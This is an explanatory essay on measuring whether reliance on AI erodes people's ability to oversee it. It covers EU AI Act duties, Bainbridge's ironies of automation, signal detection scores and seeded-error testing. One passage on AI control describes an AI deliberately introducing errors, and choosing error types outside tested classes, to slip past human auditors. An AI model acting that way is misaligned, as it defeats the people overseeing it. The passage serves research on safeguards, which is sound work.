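# Measuring whether reliance on AI erodes people's capacity to oversee it

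## Why using AI might weaken the people who check it

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system's work and have the ability and authority to detect its errors and to correct or stop it. Lawmakers, companies and the makers of AI products rely on it as a safeguard. A long-standing worry is that using AI weakens this safeguard, because people learn to judge a kind of work largely by doing it, and they get less practice when an AI system does it for them. Whether this happens, how fast, and how anyone could detect it are empirical questions. They are hard to answer because a group's performance can fall for many reasons unrelated to AI, and because someone who does a job worse without a tool may still supervise the tool well.

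Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe a plausible case. An organisation uses AI to help maintain an important software service. Staff still review changes to the code, but an automated analysis service does much of the detailed checking. The checker works well, so reviews go faster and staff less often have to diagnose a problem from scratch. Then the analysis service goes down, or the software changes in a way that puts part of it outside the checker's validated coverage. Production can continue, because code can still compile while a scanner is failing. The organisation's policy is then for experienced staff to review the changes themselves. To rely on that policy, it needs evidence that those staff can still recognise the errors that matter, and can keep doing so until help arrives. A list of reviewers is not enough to show this, and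 neither is their good record from when the checker was running. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion essay from the World Economic Forum, gives the example of a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and the same doubt applies there.

### What the law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those for sensitive uses such as recruitment or law enforcement and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers (the companies that develop such systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret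 its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, halt the system with a stop button or something similar, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Providers can build a stop button, but people need some understanding of the work to know when to press it, and an interface can't supply all of that understanding.

Deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, have a separate duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. The article does not explain how a deployer should establish that competence or maintain it once the AI does the routine work, a gap that Gan and Gan also point out. One could read "necessary competence" as a continuing requirement, so that a deployer whose reviewers had lost their skill would be in breach.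 But the article contains no test that a deployer or regulator could use to detect that loss.

Other industries have more specific rules. Under the US regulations that Gan and Gan cite, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep active status, and must pass an operating test every year. An airline pilot may serve only if they have made three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days. Counting shifts and landings is a crude way to ensure skill, but inspectors can check the counts.

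The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, loosened the general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The law also postponed the high-risk duties, including those on oversight, to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and to 2 August 2028 for those that belong to regulated products. Organisations therefore still have some time to measure what their reviewers can do before these duties apply.

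### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The worry is much older than the law. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. The paper starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

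Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while under an inexperienced operator it swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. This loss matters more because people take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

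Bainbridge's argument about knowledge applies more directly to AI. How well people can retrieve what they know depends on how often they use it, and they develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

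Bainbridge also doubted that an unskilled person could do the monitoring. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. And if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the supervisor has no obvious standard for judging whether a given decision is acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the greatest investment in training one.

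Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and contains no measurements of operators before and after automation. Some of its argument also applies only to control rooms. A plant operator may have minutes or seconds to act and needs a feel for the current state of the process, which takes time to build up, whereas a code reviewer or a lawyer can usually stop and read. But their skills also depend on practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this point to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", and adds that agents produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than a person can meaningfully review them, a difficulty Bainbridge's operators did not have in this form.

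### Three ways to miss an error

Reviewers may let faulty AI work through for quite different reasons, which researchers have given separate names.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people learn it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the two terms together, in medicine. Bainbridge's paper already contains both ideas, in the operator whose skills have gone rusty and the successor who never ran the plant by hand. The difference matters a good deal for measurement. A researcher can look for deskilling by testing the same person before and after they start using AI. Someone who never had the skill has no earlier performance to compare against, so researchers have to compare them with people who learned the job differently, and those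 people will differ in other ways too.

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it fails to flag, while using the machine. Unlike lost skill, it can affect a reviewer who still knows how to judge the work. Research that Gan and Gan summarise found it in experts too, and found that neither training nor instructions had prevented it. The AI Act explicitly mentions the bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers deals poorly with two of its causes, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. Because the bias occurs only while the AI is in use, testing reviewers with the AI switched off cannot detect it. Testing them with the AI switched on does not separate it from lost skill, since a reviewer who has forgotten how to judge the work and one who has stopped looking will both approve the same faulty item.

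### The argument in four premises

The claim that reliance on AI erodes people's capacity to oversee it is really a chain of four claims:

1. Using AI reduces how much people practise the work themselves.
2. Less practice lowers their unaided performance, meaning how well they do the task when the AI they normally use is switched off.
3. Oversight depends on that unaided skill.
4. Nothing else makes up for the loss.

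If all four links hold, AI use lowers oversight capacity. Oversight capacity is how well a person or team can tell faulty AI work from sound work, for a stated class of errors and under stated conditions. If any link fails, the conclusion does not follow. Most of the available evidence concerns a single link. For example, after their clinics introduced AI, doctors found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it. This is evidence about their unaided performance, but it does not show whether they had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

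Whether AI use reduces practice depends on what an organisation does with the time it saves. A team could leave routine cases to the machine and give its people more of the hard ones, but Gan and Gan offer a reason to expect the opposite. In their model, human skill and an automated checker both help to catch errors, so the better the checker is, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is running. An organisation that minimises its expected costs will therefore pay for less practice, even though it knows that skill will decline. In their numerical illustration, replacing the least informative checker with the most informative one raises detection during normal operation from 86.8 to 99.3 percent. The organisation then stops paying for routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its people catch 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent under the least informative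 checker. Retraining begins at once and narrows the gap to 6 points within ten periods. These figures come from assumed values and don't describe a real organisation, but they show that skill can decline without anyone being careless, and they give Bainbridge's last irony an economic mechanism.

The link between practice and skill has the strongest general support. Skills decay with disuse, and research that Gan and Gan cite found faster decay in cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than in physical ones, which is a concern for people whose job is to judge text, code or images. Ordinary software can have the same effect. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* recounts a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. It is much less clear how quickly skills decay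 with current AI tools, and in which tasks.

The World Economic Forum essay assumes that checking quality requires expertise and that expertise comes from practice. This is plausible for subtle errors, such as a necessary clause missing from a contract, but less plausible for errors a reviewer can find by running a test or looking up a source. How far skill at doing a task carries over to checking it has to be measured for each type of error.

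The premise that nothing makes up for the loss differs from the others because organisations can choose to make it false. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on simulators. She also noted that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies. Gan and Gan likewise hold that people can keep their ability to check work without keeping every task through which they acquired it. They cite evidence from medical education that simulation with deliberate practice has outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. Whether exercises can reproduce the full range of cases in routine work is an open question for each task. Better tools, a second reviewer or an independent automated check might also compensate. So the premise depends partly on what organisations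 choose to pay for, and it may hold in some hospitals but not others.

### What falling test scores can and cannot contribute

Psychologists have had to explain a similar decline before. During the twentieth century, average intelligence-test scores rose by about three points per decade from one birth cohort to the next, a trend called the Flynn effect. In some countries, scores then began to fall among later cohorts, which is called the reversed Flynn effect. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the average for young men in Denmark rose from 100 for those born in 1940 to 108.9 for those born in 1980, and then fell. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) reports that the decline in Norway began with men born after 1975. To explain the fall, researchers had to ask whether the test still measured the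 same thing, whether the same sorts of people were still taking it, and which of many simultaneous changes in society could be responsible. One of the methods they developed was to compare brothers, which removes the influence of everything siblings share. Anyone who finds that a hospital's newer doctors, or a company's newer programmers, do worse without AI than their predecessors did faces the same questions and can borrow these methods.

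Generative AI cannot have influenced these scores. Danish men born in 1980 took the test at about 19, in the late 1990s, more than two decades before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A systematic review that Hegelund and colleagues cite found reversals in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Where scores were already falling before 2022, a further fall after that would not by itself implicate AI.

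## How to measure the capacity to catch errors

An organisation whose staff check AI output is likely to know how often its reviewers' verdicts turned out to be right, how many reviewers it employs and how well they do with their usual tools. None of these figures measures oversight capacity, and some of them can improve while capacity falls.

### Figures that mislead

A reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 contracts and 20 of them contain a serious mistake. A reviewer who approves them all without reading is right 98 percent of the time. A colleague who reads them, finds 15 of the 20 mistakes and wrongly queries 49 sound contracts is right only 94.6 percent of the time. But counting only the mistakes found would give a perfect score to a reviewer who rejected every contract.

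Headcount combines people who do different jobs. Gan and Gan use the example of ICLR, a large AI research conference, where reviewers write separate assessments of each paper and area chairs reconcile them and help decide. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8 percent and the number of listed reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs rose by only 31.9 percent. Submissions per area chair therefore rose from 11.6 to 14.1, even though the growth in reviewers suggested a gain in checking capacity. Headcount also doesn't measure whether reviewers or area chairs would notice a flawed paper.

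Logs of completed reviews are not much better. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week, and they remained unsure whether their comments made any difference. Meeting such a quota shows only that somebody looked at the conversations. Faas and colleagues point out that requiring oversight does not guarantee that it works, and that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight.

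Performance with the AI switched on depends on both the person and the AI, so it doesn't isolate the person's ability to catch errors. It is still the most tempting substitute for a direct measure, because organisations can often collect it during normal work. In the simulation described earlier, the organisation that caught the most errors while its checker was running caught the fewest when the checker failed. Measuring what people contribute requires testing them without the AI and scoring the test so that no one can do well by flagging everything.

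### Sensitivity and the threshold for raising an alarm

Signal detection theory provides such a score. It assumes that a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each piece of work looks. Faulty work looks more suspicious on average, but some sound work looks odd and some faulty work looks fine. In the standard version of the theory, the levels of suspicion for sound and faulty work form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The reviewer flags everything above some threshold of suspicion.

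The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. It reflects how well the reviewer can tell the two kinds of work apart, separately from the threshold, which depends on how willing they are to raise an alarm.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but a test provides two rates from which to work out the distance between them. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that they flag by mistake. Then:

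d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

For a given proportion, the function z gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Ninety-five percent lies below a point 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so z(0.95) is 1.645 and, by symmetry, z(0.05) is −1.645. A reviewer who flags 50 percent of faulty cases and 5 percent of sound ones therefore has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. A reviewer who flags faulty and sound cases equally often has a d′ of zero, however many errors they catch.

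In an example from Gan and Gan, reviewers with a d′ of 1.645 catch 50.0 percent of errors if they accept a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and 78.9 percent if they accept 20 percent. Someone who saw only the catch rates could conclude that the reviewers had become much more skilled, when they had only lowered their threshold for flagging errors.

Thresholds also shift for reasons unrelated to AI or skill. A manager who complains about delays can make reviewers more reluctant to report errors, and people who search for something rare also become more reluctant to report it. So if half the cases in a test are faulty, reviewers will probably flag more freely than they do at work, where perhaps one case in a hundred is faulty, and their hit rate in the test would overstate their hit rate on the job. In theory their d′ would be the same in both settings, which is a good reason to report d′.

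Researchers can check the theory's assumption that the curves are equally wide by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) at several thresholds. They can get these rates by asking reviewers how confident they are in each verdict. If the assumption holds, the points should fall on a straight line with a slope of one. If the slope is different, Gan and Gan recommend a related index that allows for unequal widths.

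### A test with and without the machine

Gan and Gan propose a test protocol based on this measure, though they do not present it as a validated standard. The organisation first specifies the kind of error that people must catch, how soon they must catch it, and what information they would still have if the usual checker stopped working. For example, "a change that lets one customer read another's data, found before release, with the scanner down" is specific enough to test, whereas "bugs" is too broad. The test cases should resemble those that reviewers would face during a failure. If a checker fails because the software has changed in ways the checker does not cover, reviewers will face unfamiliar code, and a test on familiar code will overstate their ability.

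The organisation then needs cases with known answers. Natural errors are often too rare to supply enough of them, so it adds known errors of the chosen class, called seeded errors, to work that someone has otherwise verified. Software engineers have similarly planted faults in programs since at least the 1970s to check whether their tests catch them. Reviewers must not have seen the cases before, and independent experts should decide which ones are faulty.

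The same people judge such cases with and without the checker. The organisation also scores the checker's output on its own, and repeats the test at intervals with new cases. Because d′ does not account for time, a reviewer who would have ten minutes to decide in practice should have ten minutes in the test. A reviewer working without the checker can still be misled by other sources of error. For instance, the reviewer and a second AI model might both rely on the same incorrect reference document.

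### Separating the human contribution from the machine's

In Gan and Gan's worked example, reviewers at a simulated organisation wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases with or without the checker. The checker raises the share of errors they catch from 50.0 to 91.1 percent. Their d′ therefore rises from 1.645 to 2.993, which is the sum of z(0.911), or 1.348, and 1.645.

When sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add, but the values themselves do not, so subtracting one d′ from the other does not give the checker's contribution. The same rule applies to repeated measurements. Averaging four independent thermometer readings halves the random error, so four times as much evidence makes a real difference in temperature stand out twice as clearly. The amount of evidence therefore grows with the square of d′.

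Squaring the two values gives 2.71 without the checker and 8.96 with it. The checker contributes the difference, 6.25. The people contribute the other 2.71, but not all of that reflects their training, because someone with no training in the task would still notice a few errors. Gan and Gan set this baseline at 0.25, which leaves 2.46 for trained skill.

| At a 5 percent false-alarm rate | Errors caught | d′ | d′² |
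|---|---|---|---|
| People without task-specific training | 12.6% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Trained reviewers without the checker | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Checker alone | about 80% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Trained reviewers with the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| Target of 90% without the checker | 90.0% | 2.926 | 8.56 |

If the organisation required its reviewers to catch 90 percent of errors on their own, their d′ would have to equal z(0.95) + z(0.90), which is 2.926. Squaring that and subtracting the baseline gives a required trained skill of 8.31, about 3.4 times what these reviewers have. The organisation could lower this requirement by accepting more false alarms while the checker is down. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the same target requires a trained skill of only 4.26, but the reviewers would hold up a fifth of all sound work.

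The arithmetic also shows why results with the tool switched on are a poor measure of people's own ability to catch errors. The strongest checker in the simulation has a d′² of 16, and people with no task-specific training would catch about 99 percent of errors when paired with it.

Scoring the checker alone helps to distinguish a reviewer who has lost the skill from one who has stopped looking. If the reviewers in the example used the checker's evidence fully, their combined d′² would be 8.96. Suppose they reached only 7.0, which corresponds to catching 84 percent of errors. Their manager might be satisfied, since that is better than either the reviewers or the checker can do alone. But the reviewers would be adding only 0.75 to the checker's 6.25. The unaided test shows that they can add 2.71, so they still have the skill but are not using most of it.

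Automation bias is one possible explanation for such a shortfall. Another is that reviewers and the checker detect the same things, so their evidence overlaps and the squares no longer add. The checker may also only pass or fail each item, which gives reviewers less information than a graded score would. Errors that the checker misses can be used to look for automation bias specifically. If reviewers catch these errors when working alone but let them through when the checker has passed them, they are deferring to it. Sometimes the combined score is higher than the sum, which suggests that skilled people get more out of the checker than the simple model allows.

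Repeated testing can also show that the checker is getting worse. Its own d′ may fall on new cases drawn from current work, because the work has shifted away from what it handles well. An organisation that tests only its people could miss this, since the checker would still appear to be working.

### Why a small decline would go unseen

Any test score depends partly on chance. Gan and Gan calculate that with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the estimate of d′ for the unaided reviewers in their example has a standard error of about 0.25, so roughly two-thirds of repeated tests would give an estimate within 0.25 of the true value.

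Most of this uncertainty comes from the sound cases. A reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent will flag about five of the 100, but might easily flag three or eight. If the hit rate stays at 50 percent, three false alarms give a d′ of 1.88 and eight give 1.41, even though the reviewer's ability hasn't changed. Using 400 sound cases cuts the standard error to 0.16. If a reviewer raises no false alarms, the formula gives no usable d′ without a correction, because z(0) is negative infinity.

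A test of 200 cases, taken in one sitting, is precise enough for some purposes, such as determining whether the reviewers can catch 90 percent of errors. They would need a d′² of 8.56 to meet that standard. Their d′² is 2.71, with a standard error of about 0.8, which puts them about seven standard errors below it.

Such a test is too imprecise to show whether reviewers have got slightly worse. In the simulation, trained skill fades by 15 percent per period if nothing replaces it, which reduces the reviewers' skill of 2.46 by 0.37. The length of a period is arbitrary, but if it is a year, the reviewers would go from catching 50 percent of errors to about 45 percent in that time. Detecting this drop requires comparing two tests, each with its own measurement error, so the standard error of the change is about 1.1, three times the loss. A reviewer who had lost this much skill would score higher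 on the second test than on the first more than a third of the time.

Even after five years of such losses, when the reviewer would catch only 31 percent of errors, d′ would have fallen by only about 1.4 standard errors, less than the two that researchers usually require. Detecting a single year's loss by that standard would take nearly 4,000 faulty and 4,000 sound cases in each test. That is too many for one person, but an organisation could pool the results of about 40 reviewers who each took the 200-case version. It would need more reviewers if some people lose skill much faster than others. A small study that finds no decline among people who use AI is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

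### Estimating how fast skill fades

Repeated tests can show how quickly skill disappears as well as whether it does. Gan and Gan use a simple equation:

skill at the next test = q × skill now + what practice and training add

Skill here means unaided d′² above the baseline, and q is the survival rate, the share of skill that lasts from one period to the next. q is easiest to measure in people who do almost no unaided work between tests. If their skill falls from 2.46 to 2.09 in one period, q is 0.85. Most people get some practice, so researchers have to record how much unaided checking and training each person did, then use regression to estimate how much later scores depend on earlier scores and how much on practice. The records need to cover actual work, because a job title or a certificate of attendance does not show how much someone practised.

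Luck biases this estimate by making skill seem to fade faster than it does. Someone who does unusually well on the first test will tend to do worse on the second even if they have forgotten nothing. Gan and Gan correct for this by splitting the cases in each test into two halves and scoring them separately. Luck on one half does not carry over to the other, so whatever the two scores have in common reflects real ability. They then use only that common part to predict the next result, a statistical method known as instrumental variables.

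An organisation needs the survival rate to know how much skill to hold in reserve. Suppose that 10 percent of skill fades each period and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. A team that only just meets its standard when the checker fails will have 90 percent of the required skill after one period, 81 percent after two and 73 percent after three. To stay above the standard until the training takes effect, it must start with 1.37 times the required amount. The calculation assumes that checking by hand during the failure does not restore any skill, which seems pessimistic for long failures.

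### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Seeded errors measure how well people detect the kinds of error that someone chose to seed. Gan and Gan suggest several for reviewing research done by AI, including a sign error, an unsuitable statistical test and test data leaking into the training set. A reviewer might find all of these and still miss a kind of mistake that nobody has described, and adding more cases of the known kinds would not reveal this. An organisation can add new kinds of error as they turn up in real work, but its tests will always lag somewhat behind the errors that occur there.

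This limit matters more if an AI system might introduce errors deliberately. Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards on the assumption that an AI may be working against its users, already simulate attacks to test those safeguards. Gan and Gan note that such attacks could serve as seeded errors for the human auditors, whose judgement some control protocols treat as perfect. The standard would have to be strict, because a single successful attack can cause harm. To catch 99 percent of attacks without the checker, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, auditors would need 6.3 times the trained skill of the reviewers in the example. Even that would not protect against an AI that chose a type of error outside the tested classes.

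Test cases also go out of date, because AI systems and their typical mistakes change within months. Cases built around an older system's errors may contain obvious mistakes that current systems rarely make, and reviewers who have learned to spot those will do well on the test while missing subtler errors at work. Replacing the cases regularly keeps them current, but a lower score may then only mean that the new cases are harder. Including some unused older cases in each round, and reporting results on them separately, would make scores at least partly comparable from year to year.

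### Industries that already test their checkers

The rules for nuclear reactor operators in the United States come closest to a complete programme. eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* (the online federal regulations, as of August 2026) requires operators to pass a written examination and take part in a training programme that restarts at least every two years, in addition to the minimum number of shifts and the annual operating test described earlier. They must rehearse some emergencies every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and may use a simulator for what they cannot do at the plant. Every two years they must also rehearse a malfunction of an automatic control system, which is close to the situation Bainbridge worried about. Operators who have worked too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming their duties.

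Test results in this system identify where operators need retraining. But the regulations don't require a false-alarm rate, so they provide no direct model for calculating d′. The regulations may also change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible as part of a broad revision of its rules.

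The 90-day rule for airline pilots gives less information because it counts takeoffs and landings but doesn't measure how well pilots fly. Even counting practice can be difficult. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found three years later that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

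The closest match to seeded errors is in airport security. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of real luggage while screeners are at work. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the messages screeners receive when they find or miss a planted image, and when they raise an alarm with no planted image present. The system therefore records something close to both rates that d′ requires, though an alarm over a real prohibited item would count as a false alarm until someone opened the bag.

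These systems are well established. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes early American versions that stored each screener's responses so the aviation regulator could judge security teams. *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, by the supplier QinetiQ, says the company has supported the United Kingdom's regulated programme for cabin baggage for more than 20 years. Airports typically use the method to measure detection rates, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a University of Basel thesis.

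Test size also matters in airport screening. Hofer and Schwaninger examined when the data are good enough to judge an individual screener, and their findings favoured combining many results first. Later work on cabin baggage found that this took about 100 planted images per screener, and that the images also had to be difficult enough. Planted images give screeners practice and feedback that they almost never get from real threats, which are rare. This helps maintain the skill being measured, so the programme will probably understate how fast that skill would fade without the planted images.

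Threat image projection tests screeners with their normal equipment running, so an organisation that copied it for AI would still need separate sessions with the checker switched off. Gan and Gan propose borrowing from the reactor rules for those sessions: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test, and supervised work for any reviewer who falls below the minimum. They would base that minimum on the share of errors that people must be able to catch, whereas the reactor rules use hours. Planting errors in live work would also require a reliable way to remove them. A fictional bomb disappears from the screen once the screener has responded, but a planted bug that a reviewer misses will ship with the software unless someone removes it.

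## Lost skill and what can be mistaken for it

Suppose a programmer found 70 percent of the bugs planted in a test three years ago, before her company adopted an AI code checker. Today, with the checker switched off, she finds 50 percent. Her skill may have faded, but she may also have started the test without preparation, made little effort because nothing was at stake, or learned from three years of clean code not to expect bugs. Retraining would help if her skill has faded, but it would do little about the other causes. To find the cause, her employer has to change one condition of the test at a time and see whether her score recovers.

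### Skills lost and skills never learned

Deskilling can only happen to someone who once had the skill. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, a literature review by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, contrasts it with "upskilling inhibition". The term is slightly broader than "never-skilling", which others use, because it also covers experienced doctors who stop acquiring advanced skills.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, argue that researchers should evaluate deterioration in experienced doctors separately from incomplete learning in trainees. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so with practice, experienced doctors should recover sooner than trainees catch up.

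A low score can also come from learning the wrong thing. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes "mis-skilling", in which a trainee acquires a flawed skill that looks like real learning. Someone who has learned an AI system's mistakes would tend to repeat them when working alone, and more practice without correction would not help.

### Causes that leave the skill intact

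An organisation can mistake automation bias for lost skill when it sees its reviewers miss errors with the AI on. Even a fall in sensitivity does not prove that they have lost skill. In the face-matching experiments of *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, performance dropped steeply on trials where the AI's prediction was wrong, and so did sensitivity. Lost skill cannot explain these drops, because participants would have had to forget how to compare faces from one trial to the next.

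Loss of situation awareness means not knowing the current state of a case because one has not been following it. Gan and Gan distinguish an expert in this position from one who defers to the machine or whose competence has deteriorated. A lawyer who takes over a negotiation on the day the drafting system fails may not know which clauses the other side has already rejected, even if she is good at reading contracts. If she does badly on that contract but well on a new one, she was missing information about the case. Tests that use new cases mostly exclude this problem, so they may overstate how well someone would cope with a sudden handover.

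Lower effort can be a rational choice. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. The person does best by accepting whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort cost ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one loses 4, and the effort of thinking it through feels as bad as losing 1 penny. The last term is then 0.1, so someone who would be right 85 percent of the time on their own does just as well by accepting the answers of an AI that is right 75 percent of the time.

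Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people who classified distorted pictures. A bonus for independent correct answers reduced overreliance and improved results when it applied only to pictures on which the AI had low confidence. A flat bonus on every picture led participants to pursue the bonus in ways that lowered their accuracy. In an unaided test there is no AI answer to accept, but people can still give up early. Liu and colleagues studied this in experiments on persistence.

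Effort is hard to infer from behaviour alone. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a bug without any visible sign of failure. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the bug and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of the extra time must have gone into fixing the bug after finding it, so the full gap can't be taken as a difference in effort.

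The record of what participants did is more informative. In 65 of 71 attempts, they made at least one check beyond the compulsory one. Many of these checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example, and only 35 attempts included a test that could expose the bug. In five of those 35, the participant saw output that revealed the bug but didn't recognise what it meant. More effort might have helped participants who ran only generic checks, but in those five attempts the participant had already run the right test.

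After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed in a broader set of tests. The share of bugs they fixed then rose from 27.8 to 51.4 percent, although they were no more likely to make extra checks. People don't become much better programmers within one session, so missing skill probably doesn't explain all of the first-round failures. Participants may also have learned what sort of bug to expect. One said the first-round results made them suspect a trap.

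### Why people miss rare errors

When an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and people miss a larger share of rare things. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a larger difference in a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

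Experts, too, can miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1 percent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. But they would probably try harder for patients they believed were real, so low effort is an unlikely explanation for the higher miss rate in the clinic.

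People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because they demand much stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that this threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not change reliably, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was easy.

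Someone who counts only the errors caught can mistake such a shift for lost skill. Suppose a team's d′ stays at 1.645, but its reviewers become more reluctant to raise an alarm. As their false-alarm rate falls from 20 to 5 percent, the share of errors they catch falls from 78.9 to 50 percent. If they became more reluctant because the AI had improved from 1,000 errors per 10,000 items to 100, only 50 errors would get through, compared with about 211 before. So a falling detection rate does not show that the organisation is worse off. The reviewers' reluctance becomes dangerous if the AI suddenly starts making more errors, or more serious ones, while they still expect almost none.

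In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention rather than the threshold. Under either explanation, the person still has the skill.

When AI errors are rare, people also have less financial incentive to check carefully. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of sustaining human effort grows without limit as AI accuracy improves. If careful checking catches half of an AI's errors, it raises the share of correct output by 5 percentage points when the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, but by only 0.05 points when the AI is wrong in one case out of a thousand. A bonus for correct output then has to be 100 times larger to reward the same effort. A test that uses rewards to measure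 effort should therefore pay participants for each planted error they find and deduct money for each false alarm.

### What feedback does to expectations

People learn how often errors occur partly by being told whether their decisions were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger threshold shift in experiments that gave feedback after every decision. When errors are rare, most of that feedback confirms that a case had no error.

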